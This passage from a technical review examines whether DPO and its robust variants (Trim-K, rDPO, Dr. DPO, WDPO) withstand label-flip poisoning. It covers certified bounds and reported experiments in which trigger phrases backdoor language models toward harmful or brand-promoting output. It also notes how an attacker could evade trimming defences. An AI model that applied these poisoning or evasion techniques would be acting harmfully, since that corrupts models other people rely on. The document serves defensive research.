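The practical algorithms only approximate these objectives. WDPO adds a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to small changes in its inputs, and the theory behind this approximation allows a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Under the distance that WDPO uses, K flips move a dataset by up to √(K/N) times the distance between a pair and its flipped copy. A radius that shrinks at this rate is therefore guaranteed to cover only a fixed number of flips, however large the dataset.

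KLDPO weights each pair in proportion to exp(ℓ_i/τ), so pairs with a high loss count more. This helps if those pairs represent users whom the data underrepresents, but it gives errors more weight if the labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues tested changes in preferences, such as training on a reward for fear and evaluating on anger. WDPO and KLDPO degraded less than DPO as the reward shifted, but these results do not show whether the methods withstand flipped labels.

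Dr. DPO also uses a KL ball but gives high-loss pairs less weight. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, minimise

−β′ log E[exp(−ℓ/β′)],

which weights each pair in proportion to exp(−ℓ_i/β′). For two pairs with losses 0.1 and 1.0 and β′ = 1, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58. KLDPO with τ = 1 gives the same weights in reverse. The paper describes Dr. DPO as optimising against the worst case, but its inner step maximises the likelihood of the labels, so it selects the most favourable distribution in the ball.

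Wu and colleagues state that the loss under any distribution in the ball is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as N grows. This bound fails for the data distribution at the centre of the ball. If half the pairs have loss 0.1 and half have loss 1.0, the average loss is 0.55, while the Dr. DPO loss is 0.45. The bound does hold for the favourable distribution that the method selects, but under an attack the clean distribution may be a different one.

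Dr. DPO nevertheless did well against random flips. With 40% of the labels in Anthropic's HH dataset flipped, GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 61.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for DPO and 53.5% for rDPO. Dr. DPO's win rate was lower, at 56.7%, with no added flips. The wrong labels probably didn't improve the model, so differences of a few points in this test may be noise. Like Hölder-DPO, Dr. DPO can fail where flipped labels form a local majority.

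### The guarantees compared

The rates below leave out constants and curvature factors. "Robust optimum" means the best parameter for the worst-case objective with unlimited data.

| Guarantee | Threat model | Main assumptions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in learned preference (*ROPO*) | Random flips at rate ε | Policy fits every preference; unlimited data | Exactly 2ε\|p − 1/2\| |
| Distance to true parameter, rDPO (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Random flips at known rate ε | Bounded parameters; every direction covered | √(d/N)/(1 − 2ε) |
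| Margin error (Zhou and colleagues) | K chosen labels | Bounded parameters | √(K/N) + √(d/N) |
| Distance to true parameter (Zhou and colleagues) | K chosen labels | Also uniform coverage | K/N + 1/√N |
| Reward lost, RLHF (Mandal and colleagues) | K rewritten tuples | Linear rewards; one of three coverage conditions; large N | Nearly K/N, √(K/N) or (K/N)^(1/4) |
| Worst-case loss, DPO-PRO (Kim and colleagues) | Shifted label probabilities | Clean probability inside each interval; soft labels | Exact for the chosen ρ |
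| Distance to robust optimum, TPO (Jian and Yang) | Shifted groups, prompts and labels | Coverage under every shift; independent samples | n_min^(−1/4) |
| Distance to robust optimum, WDPO and KLDPO (Xu and colleagues) | Shifted joint distribution | Coverage throughout the ball; independent samples | N^(−1/4) |
| Loss under a reweighting, Dr. DPO (Wu and colleagues) | Reweighted pairs | Holds for the most favourable weights | 1/√N |

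## Trimming high-impact pairs and the certificate it gives

A pair's impact score is the same under either label, so a developer can limit the effect of chosen flips without finding them. Yang and colleagues' Trim-K method drops the highest-scoring pairs before training. A variant, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

### From scores to weights

Trim-K needs the observed dataset and an upper limit K on the number of flips.

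1. Compute the impact score of every pair.
2. Sort the scores and drop the K highest-scoring pairs.
3. Run ordinary DPO on the other N − K pairs, averaging the loss over them.

Scoring takes time proportional to N times the number of features, and sorting takes time proportional to N log N. Both happen once, before training. With K = 0, the method is ordinary DPO.

On the Reddit data with K = 48,000, Trim-K drops 48,000 pairs, whether or not their labels are right, and trains on the other 112,000. All 35,256 pairs with a score of zero stay in, so only 76,744 of the 112,000 affect training.

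Soft-Trim-K gives the pair with the r-th highest score the weight

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) for r ≤ K, and 1 for all other pairs.

The weighting approaches Trim-K when τ is small and DPO when it is large. Yang and colleagues use τ = 20,000 for the Reddit data. The top pair then has a weight of 0.09, a pair halfway down the list of 48,000 has 0.30, and the last has almost 1. This reduces the total weight by as much as dropping about 29,800 pairs would.

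### Two sources of gradient error

The goal is a model close to the one DPO would produce from all the data with correct labels. Trimming itself causes an error, because training on the remaining pairs may give different parameters than training on the full dataset. Flipped labels among the remaining pairs add a second error. Yang and colleagues bound the two errors separately.

Let S be the sum of the K highest scores and δ the highest score that Trim-K keeps. With correct labels, the trimmed gradient differs from the full gradient by

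K/(N(N − K)) · Σ_kept ∇ℓ_i − (1/N) · Σ_dropped ∇ℓ_i.

Each pair's gradient is at most as long as its score, so the first term has length at most Kδ/N and the second at most S/N. The clean bias is therefore at most (Kδ + S)/N.

At most K flips survive the trimming. Each shifts the gradient sum by at most δ, and the average now runs over N − K pairs, so the surviving attack effect is at most Kδ/(N − K). The total gradient error is at most

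Δ = (Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

This holds at every θ and for every set of at most K flips. The proof relies on the scores not depending on the labels, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot change which pairs Trim-K drops.

### From gradient error to parameters and policy

Let m now be the curvature of the trimmed loss in the training ball, which is the same with correct and corrupted labels. The step-by-step argument for undefended DPO then applies with Δ in place of B. If both runs start at the same point, stay in the ball and use full-batch steps of size at most 1/β², their parameters after any number of steps T satisfy

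‖θ̃_T − θ_T‖ ≤ (Δ/m)(1 − (1 − ηm)^T) ≤ Δ/m.

The KL divergence between the two policies, in either direction, is therefore at most ½(Δ/m)².

If the trimmed run also uses the quadratic penalty and the clean run does not, the bound changes in the same way as for undefended DPO, to

(Δ + λR)/(m + λ),

and the policy bound is again half its square. Yang and colleagues prove results of the same form for Soft-Trim-K, with weighted sums in Δ.

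### Does trimming improve the bound?

For undefended DPO, the gradient error is at most S/N. Trim-K's bound, Δ, adds two nonnegative terms to S/N, so it is never smaller. Yang and colleagues do not make this comparison, but the result follows from their formula. Soft-Trim-K's bound is never smaller than S/N either.

If all scores equal s, the numbers are:

| Attack fraction | Undefended DPO | Trim-K, clean bias | Trim-K, surviving attack | Trim-K, total Δ |
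|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010s | 0.020s | 0.010s | 0.030s |
| 10% | 0.10s | 0.20s | 0.11s | 0.31s |
| 30% | 0.30s | 0.60s | 0.43s | 1.03s |

At an attack fraction of 30%, the surviving attack term alone is larger than the whole bound for undefended DPO. The attacker can place every flip among the remaining pairs, and each of those pairs now has more weight in the average. Trim-K reduces the attack term only if δ is less than (1 − K/N) times the average dropped score. At an attack fraction of 30%, that threshold is 70% of the average dropped score.

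Scores with a long tail are more favourable to trimming. Suppose the dropped pairs have an average score of 1, the highest remaining score is 0.2, and the attack fraction is again 30%. The attack term falls to 0.09, from 0.30 for undefended DPO. But the bound on the clean bias adds 0.36, so the total is 0.45, still higher than the undefended 0.30.

The true clean bias may be much smaller than its bound, since the dropped pairs may shift the parameters in nearly the same direction as the remaining pairs. A developer cannot compute the true bias without the correct labels.

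In the ten-annotator example, every pair has the same score, so Trim-K with K = 1 drops an arbitrary vote. If an attacker flips one vote from A to B, leaving seven for A and three for B, the minimiser without trimming is 0.54 from the clean solution. With trimming, the distance is 0.69 if Trim-K drops a vote for A and 0.13 if it drops a vote for B. For a ball with R = 1.5, trimming raises the bound on the displacement from 0.67 to 2.09.

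### Curvature can rise or fall

The parameter bound also depends on m, which trimming can raise or lower. The pairs with the longest feature differences can have the largest margins in the ball, and the logistic curvature is lowest at large margins. Dropping those pairs reduces the largest possible margin from R times the highest score to Rδ. With R = 20, a highest score of 1 and δ = 0.5, the smallest curvature factor rises from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

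However, the dropped pairs may have supplied most of the information about some direction. Dropping them can then lower the smallest eigenvalue of the average v_i v_iᵀ, and if it reaches zero, it violates an assumption of the theorem. Trimming can raise this eigenvalue by at most a factor of N/(N − K), which is 1.43 at an attack fraction of 30%.

The long-run bound Δ/m remains weak despite the gain from smaller margins. For 384 trained directions and 160,000 pairs, the calculation that limited undefended DPO to 186 flips limits Trim-K to 62, a third as many, because Δ is at least 3Kδ/N. This limit holds for every choice of R and every distribution of scores.

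### The certificate at the scale of the Reddit experiment

Yang and colleagues do not evaluate their bounds numerically, so the figures below come from putting their published settings into their formulas.

The clean solution lies about 20.15 from θ_ref, so R must be at least that large. With β = 1 and feature differences of length 1, margins in the ball reach 20.15, where σ(1 − σ) is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. This is spread over 384 directions, so m is at most 5 × 10⁻¹². If 30% of the labels are flipped and all scores are 1, Δ is 1.03 and Δ/m is at least 200 billion, while the ball is only 40.3 across.

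Training for a finite number of steps helps a little. After 100,000 full-batch steps of size 0.25, the bound cannot exceed 25,000Δ, however low the curvature. This limit is below 40.3 for up to 85 flipped labels out of 160,000. With 30% of the labels flipped, it is about 25,700.

The penalty gives a better result. For λ = 0.001, m is negligible and the bound is about Δ/λ + R. The table applies this bound to Trim-K and, with S/N in place of Δ, to regularised DPO without trimming. All scores again equal 1.

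| Attack fraction | Bound, Trim-K with penalty | Bound, DPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23.2 | 21.2 |
| 0.5% | 35.2 | 25.2 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 30.2 |
| 2% | 80.6 | 40.2 |
| 30% | 1,049 | 320 |

The bound for regularised Trim-K is informative only if less than about 0.67% of the pairs, or 1,070, are attacked. Without trimming, the limit is about 2%, or 3,220 pairs. If the scores were 0.5 instead of 1, both limits would roughly double.

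The certificate is weak even below its limit. As with undefended DPO, the penalised bound can fall below R only if Δ is less than mR. Here mR is about 10⁻¹⁰, and a single flip makes Δ about 0.00002. No row in the table guarantees a smaller distance than the untrained reference policy's 20.15.

### Ten methods under four kinds of corruption

The experiments show how the defences behave where the certificate gives no information. Yang and colleagues trained θ_ref separately on the Reddit pairs with a logistic ranking loss, and started every DPO run from it. The table gives the KL divergence from the clean-trained policy to each resulting policy, averaged over 5,000 held-out prompts, where lower is better.

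Each attack again flipped 30% of the labels, and the defenders knew this rate. With clean labels, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K used K = 0 and rDPO assumed a flip rate of zero. The figures for random flips are averages over ten seeds.

| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
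| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

No method is best in every column. rDPO does best against random flips, which it was designed for, and worst against targeted ones. Trim-K is clearly best when the attacker flips the highest-scoring pairs, because it drops exactly those pairs. Its parameters then end up 8.25 from the clean solution, compared with 25.2 for undefended DPO. Trim-K ends up the same 8.25 away when it drops 48,000 pairs from clean data, so the only remaining error is the clean bias.

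Against targeted flips, plain Trim-K does worse than no defence. The parameter distances give the same ranking:

| Method, targeted flips | Distance from clean solution |
|---|---|
| Trim-K with penalty | 21.2 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 21.5 |
| DPO | 30.7 |
| Trim-K | 32.3 |
| rDPO and Dr. DPO | 54 to 58 |

The attacker's target was 40.3 from the clean solution, and rDPO and Dr. DPO ended even further from it. Regularised Trim-K did best in this table, but it started 20.15 from the clean solution and ended further away, so training on the attacked data did not help by this measure.

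WDPO and KLDPO stay between 0.089 and 0.107 in every setting, including the one with clean labels. For WDPO, this is probably because it strongly penalises moving away from θ_ref. Yang and colleagues' implementation adds 0.02 · σ(−z)² · ‖θ − θ_ref‖², averaged over pairs, which at zero margin is ten times as strong as the penalty in regularised DPO. A policy that barely moves from θ_ref is hard to poison, but it also learns little from correct labels. A row for the untrained reference policy would show how much of WDPO's stability comes from this, but the table of final results doesn't include one.

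Yang and colleagues write that their stability theorem for Trim-K "does not rank robust DPO methods" or predict which will do best against a particular attack. They also say that the experiments do not establish a general advantage for their defences. KL divergence from the clean policy does not directly measure response quality.

### Why targeted flips get past Trim-K

Of the 48,000 targeted flips, 20,232 (42%) were among the 48,000 highest-scoring pairs. Trim-K removed those flips, along with 27,768 correctly labelled pairs. The other 27,768 flips stayed in the training data.

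Flipping pairs with a score of zero does not help the targeted attack. Among the other pairs, Trim-K reduced the share of flipped labels only from 38% to 36%, even though it discarded a large amount of data.

The dropped flips were stronger than average and accounted for 59% of the attack's total impact score. The surviving flips accounted for the other 41%, but trimming also multiplies the weight of every remaining pair by 1.43, so their summed score in the averaged loss was still 59% of the attack's original total. Trimming also removed the correct pairs that would have opposed them most strongly.

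Trimming has the same limitation with random flips, though it is milder. Random flips made up about 30% of the dropped pairs, the same as their share of the whole dataset. Trim-K's average divergence was 0.039, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across seeds, so its advantage over DPO's 0.041 is slight.

An attacker who knows about Trim-K can do more damage. Anyone with the features can compute the scores, so the attacker can avoid the pairs that Trim-K will drop and flip 48,000 of the 76,744 remaining pairs that affect training. Of those remaining pairs, 63% would then have wrong labels. The theorem covers this attack, but none of the four tested settings includes it.

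The tested attack may also be weaker than it could be because the matching-pursuit solver of Yang and colleagues can choose flips that push the wrong way. It picks the pair with the largest absolute correlation with the vector it still has to cancel, even if that correlation is negative, which means the flip would add to the vector instead of cancelling it.

### How much the penalty contributes

Against targeted flips, most of the improvement over undefended DPO came from the penalty, and adding Trim-K lowered the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118. Trimming helped more when the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, reducing the divergence of regularised DPO by 26%, from 0.109 to 0.080.

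To test whether the scores matter, Yang and colleagues also dropped 48,000 pairs at random, choosing only among pairs with a nonzero score. They repeated this ten times with the same penalty. Compared with dropping the highest-scoring pairs, random dropping changed the divergence as follows:

| Labels | Change in divergence with random dropping |
|---|---|
| Clean | −0.0086 |
| Flipped at random | −0.0038 |
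| Highest-scoring pairs flipped | +0.0278 |
| Targeted flips | +0.0090 |

Dropping pairs by score helped against both chosen attacks and hurt in the other two settings. Under the targeted attack, dropping pairs at random gave a divergence of about 0.127, so about a quarter of Trim-K's gain over regularised DPO came from dropping pairs, regardless of which ones.

A stronger relative penalty could explain this. Random dropping removes only pairs that affect training, so pairs with a score of zero make up a larger share of the average. The expected gradient from the labels shrinks by 12% while λ stays the same, which has the same effect as raising λ by 14%. Dropping the highest-scoring pairs shrinks the gradient even more, so some of Trim-K's remaining advantage may also come from a stronger pull towards θ_ref. Comparing Trim-K with regularised DPO at several larger values of λ would test this,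 but Yang and colleagues make the comparison only at λ = 0.001.

### Smaller attacks and other datasets

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets, with three seeds and four attack fractions. Here the KL divergence covers only the two responses in each held-out pair, so its values are not comparable with those for 100 candidates.

| Dataset | Attack fraction | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
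|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

At an attack fraction of 5%, the penalty roughly doubles the divergence, because it moves the policy further from the clean one than the attack does. At 10%, regularised and undefended DPO have almost the same divergence on Stanford Human Preferences (0.034 and 0.035), but undefended DPO does better on the other two datasets. From 20% upwards, the penalty reduces divergence on all three. Plain Trim-K doesn't have a lower divergence than DPO at any of the four attack fractions, and adding it to the penalty changes the divergence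 by at most 0.004.

The smaller attacks also fell well short of their target. Flipping 5% of the labels left 67% to 70% of the required gradient shift uncancelled, compared with 10% to 17% when 30% were flipped. A target closer to the clean solution might suit a small attack better, so these results do not show the most damage that flipping 5% of the labels can do.

### Choosing the wrong K

Setting K too high loses clean data. If the Reddit labels are all correct and the developer still sets K = 48,000, Trim-K moves the policy by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007.

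In the budget-selection test mentioned earlier, where targeted flips corrupted 20% of the labels, Yang and colleagues varied the assumed K from 0% to 32% of the pairs. On Stanford Human Preferences, the average divergences were:

| Assumed K/N | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0743 | 0.0390 |
| 4% | 0.0788 | 0.0386 |
| 16% | 0.0875 | 0.0375 |
| 32% | 0.0886 | 0.0357 |

As K rose, the policy moved further from the clean one without the penalty, but slightly closer to it with the penalty, again as expected from a stronger relative penalty.

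Yang and colleagues chose K by its performance on held-out pairs. They selected K = 0 (no trimming) in 16 of 18 runs without regularisation, and 32%, the largest value they tried, in 15 of 18 runs with it. Neither value matches the true corruption rate of 20%. Without regularisation, a developer who sets K high enough for the guarantee may therefore get a worse policy.

### Trimming by label instead of by score

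Another option is to fit a model first and drop the pairs whose labels it contradicts most. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tests this method, trimmed logistic regression, in simulations. When flips affected only clear-cut comparisons, those with a true margin of at least 3.5, the method dropped 94% of the flipped pairs and only 0.4% of the correct ones. Its direction error averaged 5.4 degrees, compared with 8.6 degrees for DPO.

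Dropping pairs based on a model's judgment of their labels was much less useful against the feature-dependent flips that had turned DPO's direction in the same simulations. The direction error fell only from 33.9 to 33.0 degrees, because the model that judged the labels had been trained on the wrong ones. The proof for Trim-K does not cover this method either, because the set of dropped pairs depends on the labels, which lets an attacker influence which pairs stay in the training data.

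## What carries over to neural language models

A label flip shifts the gradient of a log-linear policy by the same vector at every θ, so Trim-K can score every pair once, before training. In a neural network, that vector changes during training, so several steps of the displacement proofs fail. The existing certificates for neural networks use other arguments.

### The flip identity for any differentiable policy

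Flipping pair i adds its margin z_i(θ) to its loss, whatever form the policy takes, and the reference policy contributes only a constant to that margin. For any differentiable policy, Yang and colleagues therefore obtain

∇ℓ_i^flip(θ) − ∇ℓ_i(θ) = β[∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)].

The bracket equals v_i for a log-linear policy but depends on θ for a neural network. Swapping the two responses still only reverses the bracket's sign, so anyone with the network can compute the length of the shift at a given θ from corrupted data. That length may change after a few hundred more training steps.

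A network with two weights, a and w, is enough to show the consequences. Ten annotators compare responses A and B, and eight prefer A. The network gives A the score a·tanh(w) and B the score −a·tanh(w), and the difference in their log-probabilities equals the difference in their scores. With β = 1 and both weights zero in the reference policy, the margin of A over B is 2a·tanh(w).

A flip does not shift the gradient at a = w = 0, but at a = w = 1 it shifts the gradient of its pair by a vector of length 1.74. A defence that scored the pairs at the start would rank them as harmless.

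The loss is not convex either. Starting from zero, it curves downwards if a and w grow together and upwards if they move in opposite directions. One flip from A to B reduces both curvatures by a third, so a developer can no longer compute the clean curvature from corrupted data.

A point with a small gradient can be far from any minimiser. The gradient at a = w = 0 is exactly zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, even though the nearest minimiser is about 1.3 away.

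Parameter distance becomes a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Reversing the signs of both weights leaves every probability unchanged, so two minimisers 2.6 apart produce the same policy. Small parameter changes can also alter the policy more than before. The earlier bound, which limits the KL divergence to half the squared parameter distance, relied on features of length at most 1, and a network's log-probability gradients have no such general limit.

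Some weaker results still hold for neural language models. At any given θ, flipping K labels shifts the averaged gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores at that θ, divided by N. If the clean gradient at a target θ† has a norm larger than this bound, no K flips can make the gradient zero there. The attacker may still reach the target policy through other parameters, or through a training run that stops before its gradient reaches zero.

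A displacement bound also survives, but it grows exponentially. Let B now limit the gradient difference everywhere that training goes, and let L be the smoothness constant. Without convexity, a step of size η can multiply the gap between two runs by up to 1 + ηL, so after T steps

e_T ≤ (B/L)((1 + ηL)^T − 1).

With ηL = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the limit is about 21,000 · B/L. For a convex loss it would be 10 · B/L.

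### Trim-K on a small network

Yang and colleagues tested their defences on 6,000 Reddit pairs, using a network with 272 weights. They compressed each frozen embedding from 384 numbers to 32 and passed it through one hidden layer of eight tanh units. All methods started from the same randomly initialised reference policy. The attack flipped 1,800 labels (30%) to steer training towards a policy trained on fully reversed labels.

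The table gives the KL divergence from the clean-trained policy, averaged over three seeds. In the last column, the defences recomputed their impact scores every 500 steps, out of 10,000 in total.

| Method | Scores computed once | Scores recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.213 | – |
| DPO with penalty | 0.141 | – |
| Trim-K | 0.297 | 0.294 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.115 | 0.106 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.241 | 0.227 |
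| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.128 | 0.122 |

The pattern matches that of the targeted attack on the log-linear policy. Trimming alone did worse than no defence, the penalty brought most of the improvement, and trimming added a little more. When the attack flipped only 5% of the labels, the penalty again made results worse. Plain Trim-K slightly improved on DPO at that level, which it had not done in the log-linear tests.

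Recomputing the scores lowered all four averages. For Trim-K with the penalty, the improvement was 8%, or 0.009, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.013 across seeds. Its dropped set contained 40.9% of the flipped pairs at the start and 41.5% at the last recomputation. That is about 11 more of the 1,800 flipped pairs, so dropping more of them probably explains little of the improvement.

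Yang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and do not extend their theorems to cover them. A proof would have to control how the shift vectors vary over the whole training region. If the scores are recomputed, it would also have to handle an objective that changes during training.

### Bounding every parameter that training can reach

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach that needs no curvature. It tracks an interval for each weight that contains every value an attacker could produce.

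1. At the start, each interval contains only the initial weight.
2. For each batch, the method computes a lower and an upper limit on the averaged gradient. These limits allow for any weights in the current intervals and any permitted change to at most n examples in the batch.
3. It updates the lower end of each interval with the largest possible gradient and the upper end with the smallest.
4. After training, it computes the range of outputs over the final intervals. If the predicted class wins even in the worst case, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

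Finding exact gradient limits requires too much compute, so Sosnin and colleagues use convex relaxations, which replace the network's nonlinear functions with simpler upper and lower bounds. The resulting intervals always contain the exact limits but may be wider than necessary. The permitted changes include label flips, and certifying against them does not require changing the training algorithm.

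The intervals never shrink, because every step adds the width of the gradient range to the width of the interval, even where a convex loss would bring real training runs closer together. The one-parameter log-linear example, with eight of ten votes for A, shows this loss of precision when the step size is 1 and an attacker may flip one label.

| Steps | Range of actual runs | Certified interval |
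|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.46 to 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.08 |
| 7 | 0.71 to 1.48 | −0.16 to 2.48 |
| 10 | 0.78 to 1.70 | −0.90 to 3.97 |

Every actual run prefers A. After seven steps, the method can no longer certify this.

Sosnin and colleagues applied the method to small regression networks, image classifiers and a steering model for self-driving cars. In the larger models, they fine-tuned only the final dense layers. For a classifier of retinal scans trained on batches of 6,000, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning when up to about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. The bounds for the regression networks were looser for deeper or wider networks and loosened further as training continued. Useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer epochs than usual.

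The budget n also applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. If K flips can fall anywhere in the dataset, they may all land in one batch, so covering them requires n = K for every batch. With 64 pairs per batch, covering 64 flips would mean allowing every label in every batch to be wrong.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extend the framework to data removal and privacy, and tighten the intervals with mixed-integer programming. The certificates for DPO-trained language models come from a different method, voting, which Ghitu and Wicker (2026) use in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They cite this line of work and describe their guarantees as the first for language generation.

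### Certificates from a vote

Ghitu and Wicker split HH-RLHF into 20 parts and ran DPO separately on each, using models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The 20 models vote on every token. Changing one preference pair affects only the model trained on the part that contains it. At worst, that model moves its vote from the leading token to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the lead is at least 2k + 1 votes, changing k pairs cannot alter the token.

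This argument doesn't require convexity or a training ball, and it covers rewritten texts as well as flipped labels, as long as each change stays within one part. But 20 voters can certify robustness to at most nine changes, which is about 0.02% of the 42,537 pairs in just one portion of HH-RLHF.

With one changed pair, the vote guaranteed the first token on 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. With nine changed pairs, it did so on 10% to 46%. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised that range to 42–62%, but the guaranteed text then averaged only about one token.

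Ruling out a particular unsafe response is easier than guaranteeing that nothing changes. In a test that gave the models the beginning of such a response, they provably did not continue it for an average of 20 to 25 tokens when one preference pair was changed, and 8 to 9 tokens when nine were changed.

The guarantee applies to the 20-model ensemble, not to a single model trained on all the data. All 20 models must run for every token, although a developer with enough hardware can run them in parallel.

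### How language models respond in experiments

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, ran DPO on three 7-billion-parameter models with 42,537 pairs about harmlessness. In their main attack, they flipped the labels of some pairs and added a fixed trigger phrase to those prompts. They chose the pairs either at random or with the help of a model trained on the clean data. GPT-4 then rated how harmful the responses were when the trigger was present, from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 after five epochs:

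| Pairs poisoned | Chosen at random | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, did as much damage as poisoning 4% at random. The damage also depended on training time. After two epochs, the selected pairs had raised the rating only to 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random ones.

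A certificate against label flips does not cover this attack, because the trigger changes the prompts. When Pathmanathan and colleagues attacked Mistral 7B by flipping labels only, they needed to flip about 25% of the pairs, even when they selected which pairs to flip. This had roughly the same effect as flipping 50% at random.

They also found that a lower β made Llama 2 more vulnerable to poisoning. This agrees with the log-linear result that a given set of flips moves the minimiser further when β is small. Filtering out the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs, whether random or selected.

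In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one attack, they altered 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs so that the prompt contained a trigger phrase and the preferred response mentioned a target brand or political topic. They measured how much more often the trained model mentioned the target when the phrase appeared. Averaged over four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B.

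Model size did not predict vulnerability. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. For Llama 2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention frequency rose roughly linearly with the rate. For Qwen-1.5-14B and the target "Tesla", each extra percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency by about 4.7. By this formula, a rate of 0.01% raises the frequency by only 1.6% of its starting value, which contradicts their conclusion that even minimal poisoning can substantially change behaviour. The fits also fail at higher rates. The one for Llama-3-8B and "Trump" predicts an impossible frequency of 189% when 3% of the pairs are poisoned.

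Changing the loss helped only moderately. In an attack that swapped labels and added a trigger, the targeted quality dropped by an average of 30.0 points for DPO, 28.6 for rDPO and 22.7 for IPO. The weak result for rDPO is unsurprising, since its correction assumes random flips. IPO had the smallest drop even though, at equal β, one flip shifts its gradient four times as far as DPO's in the log-linear model. The size of the gradient shift is therefore not enough to rank how robust these losses are for a neural network.

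An attack can succeed without wrong labels. Jian and Yang tested one that poisoned only the images, and every label it added was correct. The table compares this attack on Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, with one that swapped the preferred and rejected responses on unaltered images.

| Intended error | Pairs added | Success, altered images | Success, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump identified as Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
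| Red car called blue | 5% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| Red traffic light called green | 2% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

The clean dataset had 12,283 pairs, so 2% is about 246 pairs. Random image changes within the same pixel limit succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. Model size again had no consistent effect. With 5% poison, the 8-billion-parameter version called red cars blue 86% of the time, more often than the smaller model did. However, the smaller model was easier to mislead about traffic lights.

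A model that learns a poisoned preference may not act on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The share of poisoned pairs in which the model gave the attacker's response the higher probability rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for a Pythia model, and from 1.3% to 99.6% for a Qwen model. On new prompts, the models produced the attacker's behaviour much less reliably. This is probably because DPO trains relative probabilities, so a response can become a thousand times as likely as its rival and still be too improbable to appear. Even if someone proved a bound on margins for neural networks, it would not determine what the model writes.

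### Should the budget be a fraction or a count?

The log-linear bounds depend on K/N. This is reasonable for an attack on broad behaviour, because a larger dataset contains more clean pairs that counteract the change.

For narrow behaviour, the relevant total can be much smaller than N. Suppose 200 of 160,000 pairs concern one topic, they all favour the same side equally strongly, and no other pair varies in the feature that represents it. Flipping 101 of them, or 0.06% of the dataset, reverses what DPO learns about that topic, and 101 flips would still be enough if a million unrelated pairs were added. The displacement bound for this feature would also stay the same, because the extra pairs shrink the gradient shift and the curvature by the same factor.

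A trigger phrase is an extreme case because hardly any clean pairs contain it, so the clean data barely counteracts the poisoned pairs. The effect then depends on how long training lasts. Early on, each step pushes the parameters in proportion to K/N, and the number of steps in an epoch is proportional to N. The total push therefore depends on K over a fixed number of epochs, and on K/N over a fixed number of steps. Jian and Yang prove a sufficient condition for their attack to succeed after a given number of steps, so its threshold is a ratio of poisoned to clean pairs.

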